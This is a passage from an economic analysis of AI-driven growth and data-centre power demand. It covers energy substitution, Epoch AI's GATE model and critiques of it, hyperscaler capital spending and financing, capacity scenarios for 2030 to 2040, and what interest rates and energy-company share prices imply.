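John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson used US data to estimate this elasticity for energy as a whole in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), and found it close to zero in the short run. A factory with a given set of machines needs a given amount of energy, whatever the price. Over longer periods energy becomes much easier to replace, because high prices lead firms to develop equipment that uses less of it, as they did after the oil shocks of the 1970s.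 A sudden shortage can therefore stop growth that would have continued if the same shortage had developed over twenty years.

Haver Analytics' *The Age of Constraints, Part 2, AI and the Energy Reality Check* (2025) calls energy a "meta-input" because capital and labour both depend on it, and predicts that rising prices will hold back productivity. It does not estimate how easily other inputs can replace energy, so it leaves open whether growth would slow mildly or stop completely.

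If nothing can replace energy, output can grow only as fast as the energy supply and energy efficiency combined. Since 2000, world output has grown about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than energy use. If efficiency kept improving at that pace, 30% economic growth would need the energy supply to grow by about 28% a year. Growth that came mainly from computing would need a smaller increase, because the energy efficiency of chips improves much faster than that of other machines.

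### What an AI data centre could pay for power

A rise in electricity prices would affect AI companies less than most users, because chips cost much more than the power to run them. At the IEA's figure of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, a data centre that lasts five years costs about $9,000 per kilowatt per year. Running one kilowatt all year costs $876 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Electricity is then about 9% of the total, or about 5% if the site runs at the 52% capacity factor typical of the largest cloud companies. Including interest and staff would lower the share further.

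If $e$ is electricity's share of cost and $m$ is the margin by which revenue exceeds cost, a new data centre stops paying when the price of electricity has risen by the factor

$$1 + \frac{m}{e}$$

With a 9% share and a 20% margin, electricity could become a little more than three times as expensive. With a 10% margin its price could double, and with a 50% margin it could rise more than sixfold. The margin is the weak point of this estimate, because nobody knows how much AI computing will earn in the 2030s.

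A company that has already bought its chips can tolerate a much higher electricity price. It keeps running them as long as their revenue covers the electricity bill, even if it never recovers the purchase price. If revenue only matched total cost before the price rise, the company would switch the chips off at about $1.13 per kilowatt-hour, eleven times the starting price. Shortages would probably also raise the price of computing, so owners could pay more for power. Data centres could therefore outbid many other users, and scarce power would limit AI mainly by making companies wait for a grid connection.

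In a world of explosive growth, where machines make chips cheaply, electricity prices could restrain demand far more than they do today. If automated factories could build a data centre for $10,000 per kilowatt and it lasted ten years, electricity would be 47% of its cost, and a 43% rise in the electricity price would eliminate a 20% margin.

In estimating the cost of an AI worker, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a $30,000 chip uses $30,000 of energy over three years, which they describe as conservative. Such a chip draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so running it continuously for three years would use about $3,700 of electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Their result would therefore still hold if electricity were about eight times as expensive, provided that companies could get it.

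### Regulation as a brake

Laws can also create bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu list limits on very large training runs, bans on using AI in courtrooms or hospitals without human supervision, and copyright rules that keep data from AI developers. A ban on unsupervised use has the same effect as a task that machines can't do. If laws reserved 10% of tasks for people, output could rise 345-fold with $r$ at −0.65 but only 27-fold at −2.33, so a few protected professions could limit growth much more if tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

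Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints. Governments might also fear falling behind rivals. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the tight regulation of nuclear power. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they do not rule it out.

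The English comparison fits software better than data centres, because software can be smuggled abroad like a blueprint, but a company can't hide a building that draws a gigawatt. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that the size of AI installations makes them easier to regulate for now, but they expect this to change as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Governments can also restrict AI's electricity use without passing any law about AI, by refusing planning permission or a grid connection. If governments or companies acted on the 2026 calls to pace AI development, they would mostly spread automation over more years, which would lower peak growth but not the ceiling on output.

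## A calibrated simulation: the GATE model

Growth theorists study the links between AI and output one at a time, and most of their models take either the supply of compute or the cost of a machine worker as given. In March 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which simulates these links together. It is an integrated assessment model, a type of simulation that combines models from several fields and is best known from climate economics. The paper *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the equations, and anyone can run the model with their own assumptions on Epoch AI's website.

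GATE models a feedback loop between AI investment, automation and economic output. Investment buys AI chips and funds research that improves chips and software. Both raise effective compute, which is the amount of calculation available each year, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Part of that compute trains more capable AI, which can do more kinds of work, and the rest runs the AI. Automated work raises world output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in chips and research.

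GATE models the world economy as if one planner ran it. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training AI and running it. The planner foresees everything and chooses the path that gives households the most benefit from consumption over time, discounting the future by 5% a year. The results therefore show what would be best if the assumptions were true, which might be quite different from what companies would do.

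### Turning money into compute

The stock of computing hardware, $Q$, measured in operations per year, changes at the rate

$$\dot Q = I H - 0.3\,Q$$

Here $I$ is the value of new hardware at ordinary prices and $H$ is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform. The 0.3 means that 30% of the stock fails or becomes obsolete each year. Effective compute is $Q$ multiplied by software efficiency, which starts at one. Better software improves every installed chip, while better hardware helps only when someone buys it. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub says he knows of no earlier macroeconomic model that made this distinction.

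A dollar of hardware starts out performing about $10^{18}$ operations a year. Research raises that figure at the rate

$$\frac{\dot H}{H}=\theta\,H^{-0.077}\,R^{0.14}\times\frac{\log H_{\max}-\log H}{\log H_{\max}-\log H_0}$$

where $R$ is yearly spending on hardware research, initially $100 billion, and $\theta$ is a constant that makes the starting rate match the recent 27.5% a year. Because the exponent on $R$ is small, ten times the spending would raise the rate only to 38%. The last fraction falls from one to zero as $H$ approaches its limit, $H_{\max}$, which is 100,000 times the starting level $H_0$. After a tenfold improvement, with unchanged spending, progress would have slowed to about 18% a year. Software efficiency follows the same kind of equation, starting at 70% a year. The *GATE* paper puts its ceiling at 10,000 times the starting level in one place and 100,000 times in another.

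Buying hardware quickly also costs more, because chip factories and their suppliers can't expand overnight. If $x$ is the new hardware bought in a year as a share of the existing stock, the bill is

$$\text{cost}=\frac{Q}{8H}\left[(1+2x)^4-1\right]$$

$Q/H$ is what the whole existing stock would cost at ordinary prices. The 2 reflects the roughly two years it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent of 4 reflects a judgement that computing is harder to scale up than other capital, which has an exponent of 2 in the model. Adding 10% to the stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the ordinary price, adding 100% costs ten times, and adding 200% costs 39 times.

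This formula seems to overstate prices at recent rates of growth. The computing power of the world's AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate the formula implies that buyers would pay more than fifty times the ordinary price. But the model's ordinary price is what buyers actually paid for Nvidia's H100 chip while the stock was growing about that fast.

### Turning compute into work

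GATE orders all tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest. AI can do 10% of them at the start. With the default settings, this share begins to rise when the effective compute used in the largest training run reaches around $10^{30}$ operations, and each tenfold increase after that adds roughly 14 percentage points. The share reaches 100% at $10^{36.5}$ operations, about 60 billion times the largest run at the start.

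A less thoroughly trained system can do harder tasks if it uses more compute while running. In GATE, a hundredfold increase in running compute can replace a tenfold increase in training, and this tradeoff can reduce the training needed by a factor of at most about 300. This is one reason automation starts so early in the simulations.

Compute then supplies "digital workers". The number working on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Matching one person takes $10^{15}$ operations a year on the easiest task, a figure based on early software for reading handwritten characters, and $10^{24}$ on the hardest, somewhat more than estimates for the human brain. At starting prices, the chips a fully trained system needs to replace one worker would cost a tenth of a cent on the easiest task, about $32 on the middle task, and $1 million on the hardest.

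AI labour is therefore almost free on the easier half of tasks, and nearly all the demand for compute comes from the hardest ones. Matching the world's 3.6 billion workers on every task would take about $1.7 \times 10^{32}$ effective operations a year, about 17,000 times the amount available for running AI at the start of the simulation. The hardest tenth of tasks would use almost seven-eighths of that total.

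Output depends on labour, $T$, and ordinary capital, $K$:

$$Y = A\,T^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

Labour combines human and digital workers across all tasks, using the same formula that produced the ceilings in the previous section. Technology outside computing, $A$, stays constant. These are the defaults and permitted ranges for some of the most important assumptions:

| Assumption | Default | Range that users can choose |
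|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation (operations) | $10^{36.5}$ | $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ |
| Substitution parameter between tasks | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Compute for the hardest task, relative to the easiest | $10^9$ | $10^7$ to $10^{11}$ |
| Highest hardware efficiency (operations per year per dollar) | $10^{23}$ | $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ |
| Adjustment time for computing hardware | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
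| Exponent on a fixed input such as land | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |

### Fast growth before full automation

Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, report its main results in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). In the model, world growth passes 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do 50% to 70%. The optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho had expected explosive growth only near full automation, and were surprised by how early and how reliably growth took off.

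These growth rates depend on how quickly automation spreads as well as how far it has gone. When AI can already do 30% of tasks, each further percentage point raises output by about 2.4% before the capital stock adjusts, assuming digital workers are plentiful and people can change jobs freely. Growth of 20% then requires AI to take over nearly 8% of the world's tasks every year. If the same tasks took ten times as long to automate, growth would be around 2% a year. Stronger bottlenecks between tasks have a smaller effect. With Jones and Tonetti's value of −2.33 for the substitution parameter, each percentage point raises output by about 1.3%, a little over half as much.

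Epoch AI's launch post, also titled *GATE* (2025), gave growth rates during the period of automation of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%. It put AI's initial share of output at 20%, or nearly $20 trillion, which it called unrealistic. The post and Epoch AI's documentation advise users to rely on the general pattern, not the numbers. According to the documentation, the software that solves the model sometimes fails to find the best path, so users should check surprising results by changing the settings slightly.

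### Stress tests

Epoch AI added three optional settings that make the simulation less optimistic. The first, an "R&D wedge", reflects that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research because rivals copy it. With a wedge of ten, the planner acts as if research spending had a tenth of its real effect, and never learns otherwise. The second makes investors uncertain about how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assume a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could reach 100%. The third stops workers from moving to another task when a machine takes over theirs.

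With all three changes, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho compare 12% to the fastest growth East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century. The R&D wedge and investor uncertainty together cut initial AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%. Nearly all of that drop comes from uncertainty, since the R&D wedge alone hardly changes investment that year.

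The tests are fairly mild because no simulation covers a world in which automation stops at 30%. The planner may doubt that full automation is possible, but it is possible in every run, and the doubt disappears once AI passes the 30% mark. If automation did stop there, companies would most regret having built too many data centres, and utilities too many power stations.

Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, two economists who host a podcast, had the same problem in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell set the compute needed for full automation to the highest value the website allows and still got 10% world growth in 2030. He objected that users should be able to produce a future without a takeoff. Fradkin changed a different setting, which controls how early automation begins, and the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found this suspicious because nobody knows the right value.

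### Comparing GATE with the real economy

In the default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that forecast extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put the odds at around one in a thousand. The 2026 data show no sign that world growth is about to rise sevenfold.

The investment figure is even further from actual spending. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals had capital spending of about $410 billion in 2025, based on the IEA's figures for 2026. The planner's $25 trillion is about sixty times that amount, and the stress-tested 15% of output is about forty times.

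Potlogea and Ho attribute the planner's choice to the value of full automation. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value, so bringing automation forward even slightly could justify a huge investment. They suggest several reasons why companies invest less, including future regulation or taxes, the cost of robots and human caution, but say they can't identify the main one. They see the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI.

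It seems at least as likely that the model leaves out something investors can see. Golub points out that, apart from the benefits of research that spill over to others, a planner's choices should match those of a well-functioning market. Since the R&D wedge barely changes the investment figure, spillovers can't explain a sixtyfold gap. Either AI markets work very badly or some of GATE's assumptions about the cost and speed of automation are wrong. An obvious candidate is the assumption that software can do physical work without robots, which Epoch AI itself blames for some of the unrealistic results.

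### Objections from both sides

Golub mainly criticizes the model for keeping the substitution parameter fixed over time. Early AI might make experienced workers more productive by taking over routine jobs, while later AI might replace or supervise those workers. He thinks letting the parameter change could alter even the broad pattern of results. He also wants the model to include taxes and subsidies on investment, and he wants a fuller discussion in the paper of the implications of ignoring the new kinds of work that automation creates.

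He also objects to describing AI as labour that people can accumulate. Copies of an AI system start and stop as needed, so the things that accumulate are algorithms and specialised machines. This description is better for estimating electricity use, because a copy uses power only while it runs, and the hardware stock limits how many copies can run at once.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks it is far too cautious. When he ran its most aggressive ready-made scenario, the result was slower than his median expectation. As he reads the model, it effectively ignores AI that is faster or better than people at research, and that such AI could build chip factories much more quickly. He calls these assumptions "fatal". He also notes that GATE has no category for the experiments AI companies run to develop new methods, though he believes these now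 use more compute than either training or useful work.

Potlogea and Ho accept part of this criticism. GATE leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which would raise growth further. Including this effect would often make output infinite within a finite time, which would break the planner's calculation. They conclude that neither confident scepticism nor confident belief in explosive growth is justified. GATE supports the claim that fast automation would cause fast growth better than it supports any claim about when either will happen.

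### After full automation

GATE becomes less useful for the period that matters most here. In the model, training more capable AI increases the number of tasks it can do and reduces the compute it needs for difficult ones. The equations imply that both benefits end once the largest training run reaches $10^{36.5}$ operations. The planner would then stop training and use all compute to run digital workers.

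GATE gives no value to an AI that does a task better than the fully trained system. But an economy run by AI would have strong reasons to keep training better systems, for example to design better materials or factories. GATE's split between training and running AI is therefore a poor guide to the decades after automation, and the model may understate the demand for compute.

Growth also levels off after full automation, because technology outside computing never improves and output can rise only as people add more machines. The level of that plateau depends on how cheap chips eventually become, and therefore on the assumed limit to hardware efficiency, which spans a 10,000-fold range in the table.

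### Electricity in the model

Electricity is not an input in GATE. The paper's overview lists energy limitations among the model's constraints, but energy enters the equations at only two points, both far from present conditions. Fradkin could not tell whether the model covered energy.

The first is a cap on the compute the world can use without overheating the planet. It allows computing to release about 14 million TWh of heat a year, which is 1% of the heat the Earth gives off and more than 400 times the electricity the world generated in 2025. The cap is based on chips that have reached the best efficiency their technology permits. The second is the limit on hardware efficiency per dollar. Erdil and colleagues assume that electricity falls from ten cents a kilowatt-hour to one cent. At ten cents, the limit would be a tenth as high.

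Benzell suggested that energy might be part of the fixed input, which the paper describes as land or natural resources. The fixed input has no effect by default because its exponent is zero. Even if a user sets a positive exponent, the equation lets other inputs replace the fixed input fairly easily, whereas energy is harder to replace in the short run. Benzell and Fradkin would prefer a version in which the fixed input becomes a tighter limit as everything else grows.

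Chips in GATE work as soon as the planner buys them. Power stations are presumably part of ordinary capital, but the equations let the planner add compute without building them first. Only the adjustment cost slows a sudden expansion, and its two-year timescale is based on chip factories. A user could imitate some of the wait for a grid connection by raising the timescale, but the website allows at most four years, which is shorter than the wait in many places.

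The simulated growth of compute, and of the output that depends on it, is therefore too fast for any period when power is scarce. A planner who knew that connecting new chips to power might take years would buy fewer chips and spend more on power stations. Erdil and colleagues say that including electricity supply could substantially change the simulated timing and extent of AI use, but they leave this to later versions of the model.

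GATE also can't convert compute into electricity demand, because it measures hardware efficiency in calculations per dollar, not per watt. A chip that costs half as much but draws the same power counts as twice as efficient. The planner's spending is the result most relevant to electricity. At the IEA's cost per kilowatt, $25 trillion would pay for 500 to 625 GW of data centres, around five times 2025 capacity, if all the money went on construction and prices did not rise. Under GATE's adjustment costs, prices would rise steeply and the $25 trillion would buy far less.

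## Spending and market data: how much computing an economy can pay for

Companies spend far less on AI than the $25 trillion that GATE's planner chose for 2025. Their spending is still one of the best guides to power demand after 2030, because a dollar buys a fairly steady amount of power capacity. A forecaster can therefore estimate capacity in 2040 from the growth of output, the share of output that will go to computing and the cost of a gigawatt, without predicting which chips or AI models people will use.

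### What companies spend now

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution conference paper, puts capital expenditure at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, growth of about a third each year. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies other than Oracle told investors in October to expect $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, and that their third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend about $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

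Not all of this money buys computing. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. The IEA counts investment in data centres directly and puts it at $565 billion worldwide in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable, the agency expects another $4 trillion by 2030, including spending on the grids, transformers and gas turbines that data centres need.

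Investment of $4 trillion over 2026 to 2030 averages $800 billion a year, only slightly more than four companies plan to spend in 2026. The IEA therefore seems to expect investment to level off soon, and it says shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment are slowing construction. Tom's Hardware reports $32 trillion by 2050, which makes sense only as a cumulative total. Subtracting the $4 trillion leaves about $1.4 trillion a year from 2031 to 2050, or roughly 0.75% of world output if the economy grows at its usual pace. Computing's share of output would then stay close to its current level.

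### Who pays

Until recently the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres from their own earnings. Free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta over the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. With Oracle included, the companies' latest quarterly spending exceeded the cash from their operations by $31.8 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Microsoft was the only one of the five whose operations brought in enough cash to cover its spending.

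The five companies raise the rest of the money from investors. They issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta may raise $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh describes a growing range of other arrangements, including leases, joint ventures and loans from private funds. These arrangements let companies build more than their own finances would allow, but they also hide some of the debt and leave lenders with buildings that may have only one tenant.

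Whether investors keep paying depends on AI revenue, which is growing fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts when it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55 cents per dollar of revenue, down from two dollars a year earlier.

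Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at that rate. The company can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing quickly. It has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion.

### What a gigawatt costs

Published costs for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, chips included, range from about $30 billion to $50 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates $41 billion, with two-thirds going to computing equipment and one-third to the building and its power supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives a figure of $50 billion in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, though his company sells the chips, the most expensive part. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate of $30 billion for a site in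 Texas.

Estimates of the cost per gigawatt differ partly because some count only the power used by servers, while others count power for the whole site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, which includes cooling and other overheads.

The cost per gigawatt depends only modestly on the type of chip. The research firm Bernstein compared several designs and found costs between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion per gigawatt, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Prices per chip vary much more, but expensive chips usually draw more power, so spending predicts power capacity better than it predicts computing performance. A figure of $40 billion per gigawatt is reasonable for the calculations below. Using $30 billion would raise the resulting capacity by about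 a third, and using $50 billion would lower it by about a fifth.

### Replacing old machines

Chips wear out or become obsolete, so a data centre needs new investment just to stay the same size. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centres, which it expects to use for seven to forty years. Computing equipment costs $27 billion per gigawatt, so replacing it every six years costs $4.5 billion a year. The rest of the data centre costs $13 billion per gigawatt, and rebuilding it over 25 years adds about $0.5 billion a year. Keeping one gigawatt in service costs about $5 billion a year before electricity, staff or profit.

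Money spent replacing old chips increases computing without increasing power demand, because the new chips do more calculations with the same power supply. Only spending beyond replacement increases power demand.

Alphabet's six-year equipment life is an accounting figure, and chips could lose their value sooner. In a model by Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including financing and electricity. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

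### How large a share of output could go to computing?

Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 GW in the United States by 2032, which, together with work on later projects, would cost $10.3 trillion over eight years. That is 3.6% of US GDP a year, or about 1% of world output, and would be larger relative to the economy than the American canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. But his estimate starts from the pipeline of projects, and the IEA expects companies to abandon some of theirs. The IEA expects only about 120 GW of new capacity worldwide by 2030.

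Spending 2% of world output on computing would be about twice Van Nieuwerburgh's American programme. Companies would reach that level in 2030 if their spending grew by about 39% a year from 2026. Reaching 5% by then would take growth of about 74% a year, close to the recent pace. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so at 5% computing would take a fifth of all investment, and people would have to build fewer houses, roads and factories or consume less.

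The limit on computing spending could be much higher in an economy where AI does most of the work. Wages now make up more than half of world income, and much of that money could go to computing if machines replaced workers, as they do in Restrepo's long-run model. A scenario with 30% growth and only 2% of output spent on computing is hard to believe, because growth that fast would probably need more machines than 2% could buy.

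### Scenarios for 2030 to 2040

The scenarios start from 240 GW of data-centre capacity in 2030, which is today's 120 GW plus the IEA's expected additions. World output starts at $135 trillion, in 2026 prices. Each year companies spend a fixed share of output on data centres. They first pay $5 billion for each existing gigawatt and then buy new capacity at $40 billion per gigawatt:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \frac{S_t - 5\,G_{t-1}}{40}$$

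Here $G_t$ is capacity in gigawatts at the end of year $t$ and $S_t$ is that year's spending in billions of dollars. Over the decade, world output grows by a factor of 1.34 at 3% annual growth, 2.6 at 10% and 13.8 at 30%. The last column assumes that data centres keep their 2025 average capacity factor of 48%.

| World growth | Share of output spent on computing | Total spending, 2031–2040 | Part spent on replacement | Capacity in 2040 | Electricity in 2040 |
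|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | $32 trillion | 61% | 550 GW | 2,300 TWh |
| 3% | 5% | $80 trillion | 48% | 1,280 GW | 5,400 TWh |
| 10% | 2% | $47 trillion | 50% | 830 GW | 3,500 TWh |
| 10% | 5% | $118 trillion | 41% | 1,990 GW | 8,400 TWh |
| 30% | 2% | $150 trillion | 30% | 2,860 GW | 12,000 TWh |
| 30% | 5% | $374 trillion | 27% | 7,040 GW | 30,000 TWh |

Unless growth is explosive, the share of output spent on computing matters more than the growth rate. An economy that grows by 3% a year and spends 5% of output on computing ends up with 50% more capacity than one that grows by 10% and spends 2%. At 30% growth, the size of the economy matters more, and capacity would reach about 900 GW in 2040 even if computing's share stayed at 0.6%. In the largest scenario, data centres would use almost as much electricity as the whole world generated in 2025.

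Replacing old equipment takes a larger share of spending when growth is slow. In the smallest scenario, companies buy 91 GW of equipment in 2040, 65 GW of which replaces old machines. Capacity is then growing by about 5% a year, and the rate is still falling towards the economy's 3% growth. If chips lasted three years instead of six, the same spending would support only about 350 GW. The effect is smaller at 30% growth, where a three-year life lowers capacity by about a fifth.

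If the economy grows 3% a year and spending on computing stays at today's 0.6% of output, capacity would fall from 240 GW in 2030 to about 210 GW by 2040, because that spending would be too low to replace all the existing equipment. This probably exaggerates the decline, since ordinary servers cost less per gigawatt than AI chips. Still, much of the growth in power demand after 2030 depends on computing taking a larger share of output.

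The table uses a fixed cost of $40 billion per gigawatt. Automated factories could make capacity much cheaper, especially in the scenarios with 30% growth, so the same money would buy more of it. A shortage of chips or power equipment would raise the cost. Construction costs per megawatt in the United States and Canada have already risen by 21% since late 2024, Exame reports. The table also does not show whether power stations could be built fast enough.

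At the same price, GATE's $25 trillion would buy more capacity in one year than the first scenario accumulates by 2040. Replacement would then cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or 3% of world output. The lower figure from Potlogea and Ho's stress tests, 15% of output, would buy about 390 GW.

### What if revenue disappoints?

The four largest spenders could buy about 18 GW of AI data centres if they spent their entire 2026 budgets on them. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per GW per year, customers would have to pay about $155 billion more each year to cover the cost. Google's quarterly cloud revenue recently doubled to $30.7 billion and Amazon's rose by 39% to $46 billion, which together add about $114 billion a year. Only part of that increase comes from AI, and the companies also have other costs to cover. Revenue therefore looks roughly large enough, with little to spare. If Bank of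 America's forecast for 2027 is right, that year's construction would need about another $250 billion of yearly revenue.

Huang expects a gigawatt to bring in about $40 billion a year, which would easily cover its cost. Anthropic's accounts suggest a lower figure. The company took in $1.82 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, that ratio implies about $15 billion of revenue per gigawatt, or somewhat more if cloud companies charge Anthropic well above cost.

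Investors have become less patient. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost about $900 billion of market value after they reported their third-quarter results. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Customers seem more committed, as none of the 180 technology executives at large American companies whom PYMNTS surveyed between May and July planned to cut their AI budget.

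Campbell Hutcheson's August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed among Epoch AI's *AI data centers* research, argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for the leading AI companies. It was published before share prices fell in the autumn. Investors have since cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Companies with weaker finances face higher borrowing costs. The yield on bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has approached 15%.

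A slump would reduce construction long before it reduced electricity use, because owners keep running chips that earn enough to cover their electricity. Electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model, so prices for computing could fall by more than four-fifths before most owners stopped. Lower prices might also attract new uses. If they didn't, servers would sit partly idle and draw less power. The model assumes that servers run at 71% of their full power on average, and halving that would roughly halve electricity use even if every data center stayed open.

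The larger effect would come when the chips reached the end of their lives. If spending fell to 0.3% of output after 2030, about half its present share, while the economy grew by 3% a year, capacity would shrink from 240 GW to about 135 GW by 2040, not much more than today. It would probably hold steady for a few years, because most of the chips would be new, and then fall quickly. Utilities that had built power lines and generators for those sites would still have decades of payments to collect.

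But a slump before 2030 would be a poor guide to capacity in 2040. Chips need replacing so often that nearly all the capacity standing in 2040 depends on spending during the 2030s. If spending recovered, halving the 2030 starting point would lower the 2040 figure by only about 32 GW in every scenario.

### What interest rates imply about growth

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow. If many investors expected explosive growth, lenders would therefore demand higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish develop this test in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They start from a standard equation:

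$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and $\rho$ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later. $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people become richer. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\gamma$ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compare countries and find that real rates tend to be higher where expected growth is higher. In a 2023 essay they concluded that long-term rates showed no sign that markets expected transformative AI within about thirty years. Real yields on thirty-year US government bonds stayed between 2% and 3% in 2025, still close to what ordinary growth would produce.

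This is strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss it. Suppose growth stays at 2% for twenty years and then jumps to 30% for ten. If investors were certain of this, the equation above would put the thirty-year rate at about 12%. If they gave it a 50% chance, the rate would be about 5%, and a 10% chance would raise it only from 3% to about 3.3%. A bond is worth most to its owner if growth has been slow and the owner has less money, so a small chance of great wealth hardly changes its price. A difference of 0.3 points is too small to separate from other influences on interest rates.

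Government deficits, central banks and AI companies' own borrowing also affect interest rates. Bond yields rose in the autumn of 2026, but that could reflect inflation or heavy demand for loans as easily as faster expected growth. Investors might also save more if they feared that AI would take their jobs, which would push rates down even while output grew quickly. If they feared that AI would kill everyone, they would see little point in saving, and rates would rise even without growth. The equation tracks consumption, not the stock of machines that uses the electricity.

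### What energy-company shares imply

The IEA studied the share prices of energy companies since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. It found no general rise that it could attribute to AI and concluded that AI's energy demand is too small relative to the whole sector to cause one. But the values of gas turbine and electrical equipment makers, some nuclear companies and some energy start-ups had become more closely tied to AI.

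This pattern fits a shortage of equipment over the next few years better than a belief in enormous demand in the 2040s. Turbine makers can raise prices while buyers queue, but their profits would fall once new factories opened. The lack of a general rise is not good evidence of low demand either. Regulators cap the profits of many electricity utilities, so selling far more power might do little for their shareholders. An oil producer would gain little even if companies built many more data centres. Share prices measure expected profits, and competition can keep profits low even in an industry that is growing very fast.

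## Measurements: how much power computing needs

The spending scenarios convert money into gigawatts but don't show how much work those gigawatts could do. That depends on how many calculations computers perform per watt and how many calculations each task takes. Both are improving, but at very different rates.

### Chips, servers and buildings

The IEA's figure of a 30% to 40% annual gain in performance per watt for leading AI chips is close to other measurements. Epoch AI researchers compared several of them in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study for EPRI, a non-profit electricity research institute. Nine widely used AI chips improved by 40% a year, while a broader set of 47 processors released between 2010 and 2023 improved by 26%. The broader set gives a more reliable average, but the nine chips are closer to what AI companies buy. Ten years of improvement at 26% a year would make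 chips ten times as efficient as today's, and ten years at 40% would make them almost thirty times as efficient.

Some of the efficiency gain comes from using less precise numbers, which chips can process with less energy. AI models work well despite the rounding. In theory, training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could double efficiency. EPRI estimates that making this switch over five years would raise the yearly improvement in efficiency from 33% to 52%. Developers can halve the number of bits only a few more times.

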